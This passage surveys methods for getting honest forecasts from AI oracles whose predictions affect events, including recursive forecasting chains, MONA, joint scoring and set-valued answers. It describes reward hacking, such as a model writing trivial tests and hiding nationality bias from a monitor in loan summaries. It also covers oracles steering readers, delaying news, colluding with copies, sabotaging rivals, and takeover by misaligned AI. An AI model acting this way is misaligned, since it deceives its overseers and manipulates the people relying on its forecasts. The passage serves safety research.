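The candidate wins on 7 November, and the developer uses that result to calculate the October forecast's loss. The developer never has to wait more than a month to reward an answer.

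This should produce honest forecasts, as working backward from the last one shows. In October, the model does best by reporting the candidate's real chance of winning. In September, it does best by reporting the average of the forecasts it might give in October. If a debate in between is equally likely to move the October forecast to 0.8 or 0.4, the best September answer is 0.6, which is also the candidate's chance of winning as of September. The same reasoning applies to August. Arun adds that if the August model could foresee a mistake in the September forecast, the September model would have a reason to avoid it, provided it could spot the mistake equally well.

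The proposal is mainly a way to get good forecasts from a model that can already make them but cares only about rewards that arrive soon. The developer explains the whole arrangement to the model, including why honest forecasting is its best strategy. Arun hopes this would work fairly well even before any training.

If the developer does train on the rewards, the method closely resembles temporal-difference learning, a family of reinforcement-learning methods that use later estimates to correct earlier ones. The update rule is

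*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α[*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)],

where *V*(*s*) is the estimated value of the current state, *V*(*s*′) is the estimate for the next state, *r* is any reward received in between, γ is the discount factor, and α sets the size of the correction. For the election, *V*(*s*) is the August forecast and *V*(*s*′) is the September one. No outcome arrives between them, so *r* is 0, and nothing is discounted, so γ is 1. With α at 0.1, the rule moves the August estimate from 0.55 to 0.555, a tenth of the way to 0.60.

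With a chain of near rewards, a model that makes a forecast about a vaccine in October 2026 gets its reward in November, when it may still be in training, instead of five years later. The developer can also train on questions at every stage in the same month. Some will resolve and provide real outcomes, while others will have five years left and provide only the next forecast.

### Whether the chain makes the oracle myopic

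The incentivized episode now lasts a month, so training no longer directly rewards a plan that sacrifices accuracy this month for a gain in 2029. But the oracle can still benefit within a month by making a distant event more certain.

The reason lies in how the Brier loss divides over time. Let *p* be this month's honest forecast and *p* + *d* next month's. The current forecast already takes account of everything the forecaster knows, so the change *d* averages zero. The average uncertainty left next month is therefore

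E[(*p* + *d*)(1 − *p* − *d*)] = *p*(1 − *p*) − E[*d*²],

where E means the average over everything that might happen. On average, uncertainty falls by exactly the expected squared change, which is also the expected loss on this month's forecast. Once the question resolves, no uncertainty remains, so the expected monthly losses must add up to *p*(1 − *p*), the expected Brier loss of a single forecast scored at the end.

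*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) proves this for any honest forecaster who updates correctly on new information. Its example is someone who watches two coin tosses and forecasts whether both will land heads. The forecast starts at 1/4. If the first coin lands heads, the forecast rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, so the squared changes add up to 5/16. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to 0 and stays there, so the sum is 1/16. The average is 3/16, or 1/4 × 3/4.

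Suppose a question resolves in ten years and has a 50% chance of resolving yes. The expected losses total 0.25, or about 0.0021 a month if uncertainty falls evenly over the 120 months. If the oracle's answer discourages investors and lowers the chance to 30%, the total falls to 0.21 and the monthly share to 0.00175. The oracle's expected loss next month falls because the event has become more predictable, even though it is still ten years away. Next month's forecast is a useful stand-in for the outcome because it responds to changes in the chance of the event, including changes that the oracle caused.

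The smaller reward does help to keep the stated probability honest. Suppose the ministry reads only this month's forecast and reacts before the next one, so that the chance becomes *f*(*p*) and next month's honest forecast averages *f*(*p*). If a share *k* of the uncertainty disappears by then, the expected loss is

(*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *kf*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)).

The penalty for error stays the same, but the penalty for uncertainty shrinks to a fraction *k* of its previous size. If the reaction function is 0.2 + 0.4*p*, an oracle scored on the final outcome does best by reporting 0. When *k* is 1/120, the best report is 0.332, very close to the fixed point of 0.333.

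The chain offers less protection against influence through the explanation. When the oracle was scored on the outcome, using the explanation to lower the chance from 0.30 to 0.29 brought a gain that equaled the standard error after about 2,000 questions. With 120 monthly scores, the gain is only 0.000034 per answer, but the scores also vary less at random. If monthly changes follow a bell curve, the gain equals the standard error after about 5,000 answers. The developer could collect those in one month instead of ten years, so training might reinforce the influence much sooner.

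News doesn't arrive evenly either. Suppose a trial result due next month will move the forecast from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1. This month's expected loss is then 0.16, nearly 80 times the monthly average for a ten-year question. If the oracle can persuade the laboratory to publish a month later, its loss almost disappears and falls on the next forecast instead. The chain therefore creates an incentive to postpone news that an oracle scored only on the final outcome wouldn't have, because the delay doesn't change the total loss.

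The chain also relies on the model already being myopic. Suppose the September forecast was 0.7 and a scandal then lowers the candidate's chance to 0.3. If the October model honestly reports 0.3, the September forecast gets a loss of 0.16. If it reports 0.5 instead, it adds 0.04 to its own expected loss but cuts the September loss to 0.04, so the total falls by 0.08. A model that cared about the total reward of all its copies would therefore update its forecasts gradually after bad news, and readers would get out-of-date forecasts. The temporal-difference rule doesn't reinforce this behavior, because it corrects only the earlier estimate. But the proposal relies on motives the model already has, and a beyond-episode reward-seeker would already have a motive to delay its updates.

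Arun also worries that a model could collude with its later copies, but doubts that it could influence the world much just by answering the same question repeatedly. A model could spread out bad news without affecting the world, though.

### Bias along the chain

Some errors enter the chain only once. If the model is poor at forecasting elections, its October forecast will be poor, and the August forecast will inherit that error without adding to it. But a bias that affects every answer can build up along the chain. Arun gives the example of a model that cares about reward but also likes to give optimistic answers, and knows that its later copies do too.

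Under the Brier loss, a fixed preference for higher numbers adds the same amount at each step. If it adds one percentage point, the final forecast is one point too high, and the forecast before it is two points too high, because the model correctly predicts the final forecast's bias and adds another point. The vaccine question has 63 monthly forecasts between October 2026 and January 2032, so an honest first forecast of 0.10 would become 0.73. Arun calculates that the bias would grow exponentially under the logarithmic score.

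Training can correct this, because each forecast is on average one point higher than the next. Honest forecasts on the vaccine question would typically move by about four points a month, so the standard error of the average change would shrink to the size of the bias after about 14 forecasts. A few hundred forecasts would make the drift obvious. A developer who asks for a chain of forecasts but never trains on the rewards doesn't get this correction.

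*Martingale Score* (2025) also tests for predictable changes in belief, by measuring whether a language model's current belief predicts the direction of its next change. It shouldn't if the model updates correctly. This test would detect a model that grows more confident in its existing view whatever it learns, but it could miss a steady drift of one point a month, because the drift is the same at every level of belief.

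Augenblick and Rabin instead compare the sum of squared changes with the fall in uncertainty. The two should be equal on average. They applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. Prices on Betfair, a large betting exchange, nearly passed once the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise. They say other tests are better at finding drift towards one particular outcome.

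Random variation in a model's answers also matters when the monthly losses are small. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies both tests to language-model agents, explains that noise with variance σ² in each stated belief adds 2σ² to the expected squared change. If a model's answers vary by three percentage points when nothing has changed, the noise adds 0.0018 a month, nearly as much as the whole expected loss on the ten-year question. It doesn't change which answer is best on average, but it makes good answers harder to recognise. Averaging several answers each month would reduce the noise.

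### The final reward

If the last forecast weren't scored against the real outcome, the forecasts would only have to agree with one another, and a model could answer 0.5 every month without receiving a loss. Scoring the last forecast against the outcome rewards that forecaster for accuracy. The forecaster before it is rewarded for predicting that forecast, so it also gains by being accurate, and so on back to the start.

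The first forecaster never receives that final reward. On the vaccine question, its reward depends only on the November 2026 forecast, so the 2032 outcome matters to it only if it expects the developer to keep asking and scoring for more than five years. If it expects the developer to lose interest in 2029, the chain effectively ends with the grade the developer gives then. If it suspects that the whole exercise is a test with no real rewards, it may go back to writing answers that look good. Arun thinks this suspicion could be a serious problem for a developer with no record of keeping its promises to AI systems, although a model that expected a reward only some of the time might behave almost as well as one that always expected it.

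Whoever controls the final reward can also influence every earlier forecast. Arun considers asking a model whether misaligned AI systems will take over. If the model predicts that those systems would then control the rewards, it has an incentive to forecast whatever they would reward, and each earlier forecaster has an incentive to predict that answer. Arun therefore recommends the method mainly for events that should resolve well before any such takeover. A developer could instead ask about early warning signs, such as safety controls starting to fail, and score the forecasts while people still control the rewards. Measuring the signs just before a takeover would be too late, because the last forecaster might still be responding to rewards it expected soon afterwards. Tampering with the measurements used for the final score would distort the earlier forecasts in the same way.

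Arun doesn't claim that the chain prevents self-fulfilling forecasts. In one of the proposal's scenarios, several AI companies ask a shared forecaster whether their competitors will stay cautious about releasing new systems over the next six months. The forecaster predicts that most will speed up. Each company reads this, decides that slowing down alone is too risky, and speeds up. The forecast is accurate mainly because the companies believed it. Monthly scoring wouldn't discourage such a forecast, because the companies' reactions would already have made the next one more confident.

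The problem becomes harder if the model also acts in the world between forecasts. A developer could use it only for forecasting, but Arun points out that this might make it much less useful. Other ideas include asking what would happen in a world without recursive forecasters, or building a model that ignores how its predictions affect other agents. Arun expects both to need more work before they could fit this method.

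### Rewarding foresight instead of outcomes

MONA, the myopic training method that Lindner discussed with Filan, also gives rewards early, but it excludes the consequences of an action from the reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, compare it with ordinary reinforcement learning, which also counts later rewards. MONA trains a system to maximise only

*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ,

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. The overseer can think years ahead, but its approval must not depend on observing what the action actually led to.

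In a causal influence diagram of ordinary training, paths run from the current action through every later state to every later reward. Under MONA, the only paths to a reward that counts for that action run through the immediate state. The system therefore can't gain by setting up a trick that would earn reward only several steps later, though it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action.

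Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on programming problems. The model first wrote tests and then wrote code to pass them, and could earn reward for both. With ordinary training, it learned to make the tests trivial. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. With MONA, the model earned less of the measured reward but did much better on tests it hadn't written.

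In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then used only its summary to accept or reject the applicant. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while income minus expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision received a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model trained with MONA scored roughly 0.4. The ordinarily trained model scored higher without being penalised, because it had learned to describe English applicants' finances more negatively than Welsh applicants' identical finances. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

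The model in training went back to secretly using nationality when the researchers made approval depend on results. They gave each of its summaries to a frozen model, which no longer learned, and based approval on whether the frozen model made the rewarded decision. The model in training learned to write summaries whose tone steered that decision. Recursive forecasting has a similar weakness, because next month's forecast reflects what people did after reading this month's.

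MONA suits an oracle's other actions better than its forecasts. If the oracle also analysed the vaccine laboratory's trial data, the overseer would judge the analysis on its own merits, and a careless analysis would earn nothing for making the forecast come true. But the forecast is a single action, and Farquhar and colleagues say MONA doesn't prevent a system from exploiting its reward in a single step. If the overseer approves forecasts that look well reasoned, the oracle has the same incentive as Requiem.

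The overseer's foresight also limits what the system can learn. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that human experts at first took for a blunder. A system trained with MONA would probably not have learned the move, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

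Good approval may be difficult to automate. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studied the third of the original test environments, a small grid where a program should push one box into a hole but can cheat for more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the released results, the program cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. After MONA with an ideal overseer, it never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the ideal overseer with simple learned classifiers, the best run showed no cheating, but the program did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. The training was very short, most settings had a single run, and a program that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat.

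For a five-year vaccine programme, the overseer would need good long-range forecasts to decide which actions to approve. It could get them from a recursive forecaster, but Arun warns that the forecasts would become much less reliable if a developer trained another system to score well on them. Farquhar and colleagues see a similar danger in using a prediction market. Traders in the loan example might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

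## Competing predictors and rules for choosing among self-fulfilling answers

A founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors and staff will read the answer, and they will put in more money and effort if the probability is high. In this example from Heitzig, the reaction function has three fixed points, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, each of which would be correct if the oracle announced it. The choice among these correct answers therefore has a large effect on the founder's future.

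Rewarding accuracy doesn't determine which forecast the oracle will choose. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected Brier loss of 0.09. The oracle can reduce this to 0.05 by announcing 0, which leaves the startup a 5% chance of success, or 1, which gives it a 95% chance. The reward therefore favors extreme forecasts but doesn't favor the startup's success over its failure, so the choice between 0 and 1 depends on something the developer never specified.

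Developers could try to teach the oracle which answer is better for humanity, but Rubi and Johannes point out that oracles were meant to avoid that problem. Under several other proposals, people would still read the answer and react to it, but developers would try to remove anything the oracle could gain by steering them.

### Scoring predictors against each other

Under Hudson's joint scoring rules, two or more predictors answer the same question, and each one's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others. Suppose two predictors report *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the event has probability *q*. With the Brier loss, the first predictor's expected reward is

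[(*p*₂ − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)] − [(*p*₁ − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)] = (*p*₂ − *q*)² − (*p*₁ − *q*)².

The *q*(1 − *q*) term cancels out. It gave a single oracle an incentive to make the world more predictable, but with two predictors, a more predictable world improves both scores equally, so neither gains an advantage over the other.

GRPO already does something similar when it subtracts the group's average reward. Hudson's design adds a separate forecast for each decision people might make, and a rule for acting on those forecasts.

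In one of Hudson's examples, patients in an intensive care unit have a 90% risk of dying, which extra care would cut to 20%. The unit asks a single oracle to forecast the risk with and without extra care, then chooses the option with the lower forecast. The oracle does best by reporting 90% without extra care and something higher, say 95%, with it. The patients then get no extra care, and the oracle's expected loss is 0.09. Honest forecasts would have led to extra care and an expected loss of 0.16, because outcomes are harder to predict at a 20% risk than at a 90% risk.

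If a second predictor honestly reports 20% with extra care, the unit gives the care, because it acts on the more favourable forecast for each option. The dishonest predictor's expected reward is then −(0.95 − 0.20)², or about −0.56, and the honest predictor's is about 0.56. If both had told the same lie, both would have received zero, and either could have earned 0.56 by switching to the truth. Overselling a bad option also fails, because if both predictors do it, either can beat its rival by switching to the truth. The switch doesn't change the decision, since the unit still acts on the other's more favourable forecast.

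Hudson proves that this works under three conditions: at least two predictors compete, all of them know the true probabilities, and the decision-maker judges each option by its most favourable forecast and picks the best. In any equilibrium, where no predictor can gain by changing only its own report, she chooses what she would have chosen if she had known the true probabilities, and every predictor is honest about that option. The developer never has to specify which outcomes are good. Hudson also proves that, among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scores of this form can guarantee this whatever the decision-maker prefers, so developers are unlikely to get the guarantee by accident.

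Forecasts for rejected options are less reliable. Suppose the health ministry will fund one of two vaccine programmes, whose true chances of success are 50% and 40%. If one predictor reports 0 for the weaker programme, the other can report 51% for it, get it funded, and win with a squared error of 0.01 against 0.16. But if the weaker programme's chance is only 25%, a predictor can safely report 0, because a rival would have to exaggerate by slightly more than 25 points to get the programme funded, and would then have the larger error. The ministry could get honest forecasts for more programmes by sometimes choosing at random among those it finds acceptable, but each random choice might commit five years of money to the second-best programme.

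The options also have to be specific. If an option is just "fund this programme", a forecast can still influence how generous the funding is. Hudson proposes listing very detailed options and searching them by repeatedly comparing one half of the list with the other, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand options.

### A toy test

Hudson tested joint scoring in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker with random preferences usually took the action whose forecast looked best. Hudson let the training algorithm adjust each prediction based on its effect on the decision. This made manipulation more likely to appear, though a developer wouldn't normally train a model this way.

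Without joint scoring, the model became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, because it steered her towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and her results stopped improving earlier and at a lower level than with joint scoring. The drop reinforced itself, because the worse the forecast for an action became, the more the model gained by making sure nobody took it.

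Joint scoring prevented manipulation in both versions that Hudson tried. In one, the model competed with an exact copy of itself. In the other, random changes inside the network made the two forecasts slightly different. The second version also removed manipulation from a model that had already learned it, and did so faster and more completely than cutting the decision-maker's reaction out of the update. Hudson speculates that when forecasts differ, the more accurate predictor has an incentive to get the disputed action chosen, and that this corrects errors about neglected actions.

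The results held with the Brier score in place of the logarithmic score and with more than two competitors. The experiment is a good check on the algebra, but because it used tiny networks facing one immediate decision, it is weak evidence about language models whose readers have five years to react to a forecast.

### Collusion, unequal knowledge and action

The predictors' rewards always add up to zero, so predictors that cared about their combined reward would lose nothing by telling the same lie. This is worse than using a single oracle, which would incur at least a small penalty for skewing a forecast to make other questions easier. Either predictor could gain by breaking the agreement, and training would reinforce a break that happened by chance. But copies of one model may not break it. Rubi and Johannes fear that an oracle would treat its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice,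 in which case it would expect a tie whatever it said.

Using two different models makes collusion less likely but violates the assumption that both know the truth. Suppose the programmes' true chances are 50% and 45%, and one predictor knows both. Its rival is right about the first but puts the second at 20%. If the informed predictor is honest, the ministry funds the first programme and its reward is zero. If it instead reports 51% for the second, it gains because the ministry funds the programme its rival misjudges, and its reward is (0.20 − 0.45)² − (0.51 − 0.45)², or about 0.06.

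Hudson leaves unequal knowledge between predictors as an open problem. The random differences in the toy test didn't lead to dishonesty, but they gave neither predictor a lasting advantage. Models from two companies would probably each have lasting advantages in different fields.

Competition increases the reward for sabotage when a predictor can influence the outcome, because sabotage also makes the rival's forecast less accurate. Suppose the footballer's team has a 60% chance of winning and a rival forecaster reports 0.6. If the footballer forecasts 0.05 and throws the game, his expected reward is (0.60 − 0.05)², or about 0.30. When he was scored alone, the same strategy reduced his expected loss by only 0.19. The gain disappears if the rival anticipates the sabotage, so the footballer also has an incentive to keep it secret. Joint scoring therefore suits systems that do nothing except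 predict.

Making predictors compete doesn't shorten the wait either. The developer stores both vaccine forecasts in October 2026 and compares them with the same outcome in January 2032. If the world becomes more predictable in the meantime, both scores improve, so even over five years neither predictor is rewarded for making it more predictable. But a predictor that can act would have five years to make its rival's forecast wrong.

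The theorem also assumes one decision-maker with a known list of options. The ministry comes close to this in 2026, although other funders and later budgets will matter. The founder's case doesn't fit, because dozens of investors and employees react separately. A developer could still have two predictors compete on the founder's plain question. Suppose the investors read only the first answer, *p*, and the second predictor sees *p* before answering in private. The second predictor does best by reporting the true chance *f*(*p*), so the first predictor's expected reward is −(*p* − *f*(*p*))². This is zero at every fixed point and negative everywhere else.

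If the rival had to answer without seeing *p*, the first predictor could gain by announcing a forecast the rival didn't expect. On the little-traded share, it could announce 1 while the rival reported 0.5, and win by 0.20. When the rival answers second, the first predictor no longer has an incentive to move its forecast towards 0 or 1, but it has no reason to prefer any one of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 over the others.

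### Treating the reaction as given

A developer can get a similar effect by changing the update instead of the reward. As the forecast *p* changes, the expected Brier loss changes at the rate

2(*p* − *f*(*p*)) + *f*′(*p*)(1 − 2*p*).

The first term comes from the error in the forecast, and the second from the forecast's effect on the event. A stop-gradient that treats *f*(*p*) as a constant removes the second term, so training settles only where *p* = *f*(*p*). Competing with an exact copy gives the same update, which is why Hudson found the two methods behaved alike.

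This is useful for late rewards because the developer doesn't need to know the reaction function. In January 2032, the developer has a stored forecast of 0.1 and an outcome of 1 or 0. If the model outputs its probability as a number that training can adjust directly, the developer can move that number a little towards the outcome. Over many such questions, these adjustments move forecasts towards *f*(*p*) on average, and they give the model no credit for influencing the event. A language model that writes its forecast as text is harder to train this way, because reinforcement learning also gives the text credit for an outcome it helped to cause.

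Steering could return even with a clean update. Hudson points out that a model may have learned to search for whichever forecast will score best, that selection among models can favour those that influence outcomes, and that a model trained only on past events may behave differently once its forecasts affect the future.

Repeated retraining also treats the reaction as given, since each new model learns from the outcomes that followed the previous model's forecasts. Which fixed point it reaches depends on the slope of the reaction function. If the slope at a fixed point is between −1 and 1, small errors shrink each round. In Heitzig's example, the slope is about 0.49 at 0.1, 1.17 at 0.8 and 0.79 at 0.9, so a small error shrinks by about half each round near 0.1 and grows by about 17% near 0.8.

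As in the bank-run example, a small difference in the first forecast can therefore decide the outcome. If a developer retrains on many startups like the founder's, forecasts that start at 0.79 eventually fall to 0.1, while those that start at 0.81 rise to 0.9.

If there is no fixed point, retraining may never settle on one forecast. Suppose the intensive care unit asks for a single forecast and gives extra care whenever the predicted risk of death is above 70%. A forecast of 90% leads to extra care, and 20% of the patients die. The next model learns to forecast 20%, so the patients get no extra care and 90% die. The model after that forecasts 90% again.

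A capable model might go through such rounds in its own reasoning. Rubi and Johannes imagine an oracle whose model of the world includes people consulting a system like itself, but doesn't connect that system's answer with the one the oracle is giving. To predict the world, the oracle has to predict the other system's answer, which depends on yet another system's answer, and so on until the answers agree. The oracle thus reaches a fixed point without selecting it for any purpose. Rubi and Johannes think this could be safer than deliberate selection, but worry that nobody knows which fixed point the oracle will reach.

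### LawZero's condition for released answers

Bengio and colleagues separate estimating the reaction from choosing the answer. LawZero's Predictor estimates how likely the event would be after each number that the system might publish. Other software, called the Scaffold, decides what to publish. The published number *q* should satisfy

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(*Q̃*(*y* | *x*) = *q*)),

where *Q* is the Predictor's estimate, *Q̃* is the published answer, *y* is the event and *x* is the background information. The word "do" marks publication as an intervention, something imposed on the world from outside. Publishing 0.9 may change the estimate of what investors will do next, but not the estimate of how good the founder's product already was.

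This is the fixed-point condition, except that it uses the Predictor's model of how investors react instead of their actual reaction. If the Predictor misjudges investors, a number can pass the test and still be wrong.

The Predictor has a single answer to each question of the form "what if we publish 0.8?", and it receives no training signal through the published number. The Scaffold chooses among 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and it must follow explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the least predicted harm. This is better than leaving the choice to an unknown feature of a network, but it is still a choice about the future of the founder and of her competitors, who might prefer 0.1.

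If no number satisfies the condition, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the Scaffold could release one that comes close. In the intensive care unit with the 70% threshold, the closest is 0.70. It is wrong by 20 points, while every higher forecast is wrong by at least 50. But 0.70 isn't above the threshold, so the patients get no extra care and 90% of them die. LawZero's guardrail might not prevent this, because publishing 0.70 adds no harm if the unit gives no extra care by default.

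The Scaffold can apply the condition in October 2026 without waiting for the vaccine outcome, which does not affect the Predictor's reward. However, the Predictor has to estimate how the ministry and everyone else will react over more than five years, and nobody can check that estimate until those years have passed.

### Answering with a set

Heitzig objects to any rule that leaves the system a choice among self-fulfilling answers, because a capable system could use that choice to favour outcomes it likes. He proposes that the system instead report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule. He doesn't try to stop the answer from influencing people, since they asked in order to be influenced.

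Let *f*(*C*) be the startup's chance of success if the oracle announces the set *C*. An obvious requirement is that *f*(*C*) should lie somewhere in *C*, but this is too weak. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} both pass, and so does the useless answer "anything from 0 to 1". It also ignores readers who narrow the answer down. An investor who reads "0.1 or 0.9" may decide to believe only 0.9 and act on that. Heitzig therefore requires

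*C* = {*f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C*},

where *C*′ stands for every selection that a reader could make from *C*, including all of it and none of it. However readers narrow the answer, the resulting chance must be in the set, and every number in the set must result from some way of narrowing it.

Many sets can meet this requirement, and the oracle reports the one contained in all the others. This smallest set always exists, even if the reaction function is discontinuous, because enlarging *C* only adds to the selections that readers can make and so never removes a possible reaction.

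Computing the set starts with the empty set, which stands for giving no answer. In Heitzig's example, the startup then has a 40% chance, so 0.40 is added. Announcing 0.40 would lead to a chance of 0.31, so 0.31 is added too. Announcing 0.31 alone would lead to 0.23, and announcing both numbers would lead to 0.27. Repeating this produces every number from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered numbers up to 0.40. The set can grow very fast, from 4 numbers to as many as 16 and then 65,536, so a practical system would round it outwards to a fixed precision.

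The rule gives an answer even when no single number could be right. Suppose the intensive care unit gives extra care only when a forecast prompts it, and responds to any set of numbers by either giving extra care or withholding it. The oracle then reports both 0.2 and 0.9, which at least suggests to the doctors that the outcome depends on their response.

The result is simpler if the answer has to be an interval. Heitzig assumes that the reaction function is continuous and never decreases, and that readers react to a range no more extremely than they would to some single number within it. The interval then runs from the no-answer baseline to the fixed point reached by starting there and asking repeatedly. In the vaccine example, where the chance is 0.3 if nobody reads a forecast and 0.2 + 0.4*p* otherwise, the oracle would report an interval from 0.30, the counterfactual oracle's answer,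 to 0.33, the answer that retraining would approach.

The founder gets a less helpful reply. Her smallest set leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, although both would come true, because the baseline of 0.40 is below the tipping point at 0.8. Heitzig also offers a variant that must include every self-fulfilling number. It gives her a range of 0.10 to 0.90, which is too wide to help her much. After reading it, she would have about a 41% chance, almost the same as with no answer. The designers decide which variant to use.

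The interval also depends heavily on the baseline estimate. Under the assumptions for intervals, a baseline of 0.79 would give the founder an interval reaching down to 0.10, while a baseline of 0.81 would give one reaching up to 0.90. Although the oracle no longer picks the answer, a small bias in the baseline could have nearly the same effect as letting it pick.

Training is difficult too, because sets are hard to elicit with a proper score. A forecaster who reports "0 to 1" is never wrong, and nobody can tell from a single yes-or-no outcome that a narrower set was better. Heitzig proposes training a network to give one probability for each set the oracle might announce, and using a separate search to construct the final set. The developer can then apply an ordinary score to the network's forecast for the announced set.

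This prevents steering only if no training signal passes back through the search result. If the developer rewarded the network for its accuracy after deployment, the network could earn more by misstating what would follow from other announcements, because that could change which set the search selected. Those misstatements would never be penalised, just as false forecasts about programmes that the ministry never funds are not. A late reward therefore needs the same precaution here as with a single number.

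Heitzig has tried the method only on invented reaction functions. He lists estimating the real one as an open question, because only the announced answer gets an outcome. For the vaccine question, the network would have to estimate the effects of many sets in 2026, and only one of those sets would get an outcome, in January 2032.
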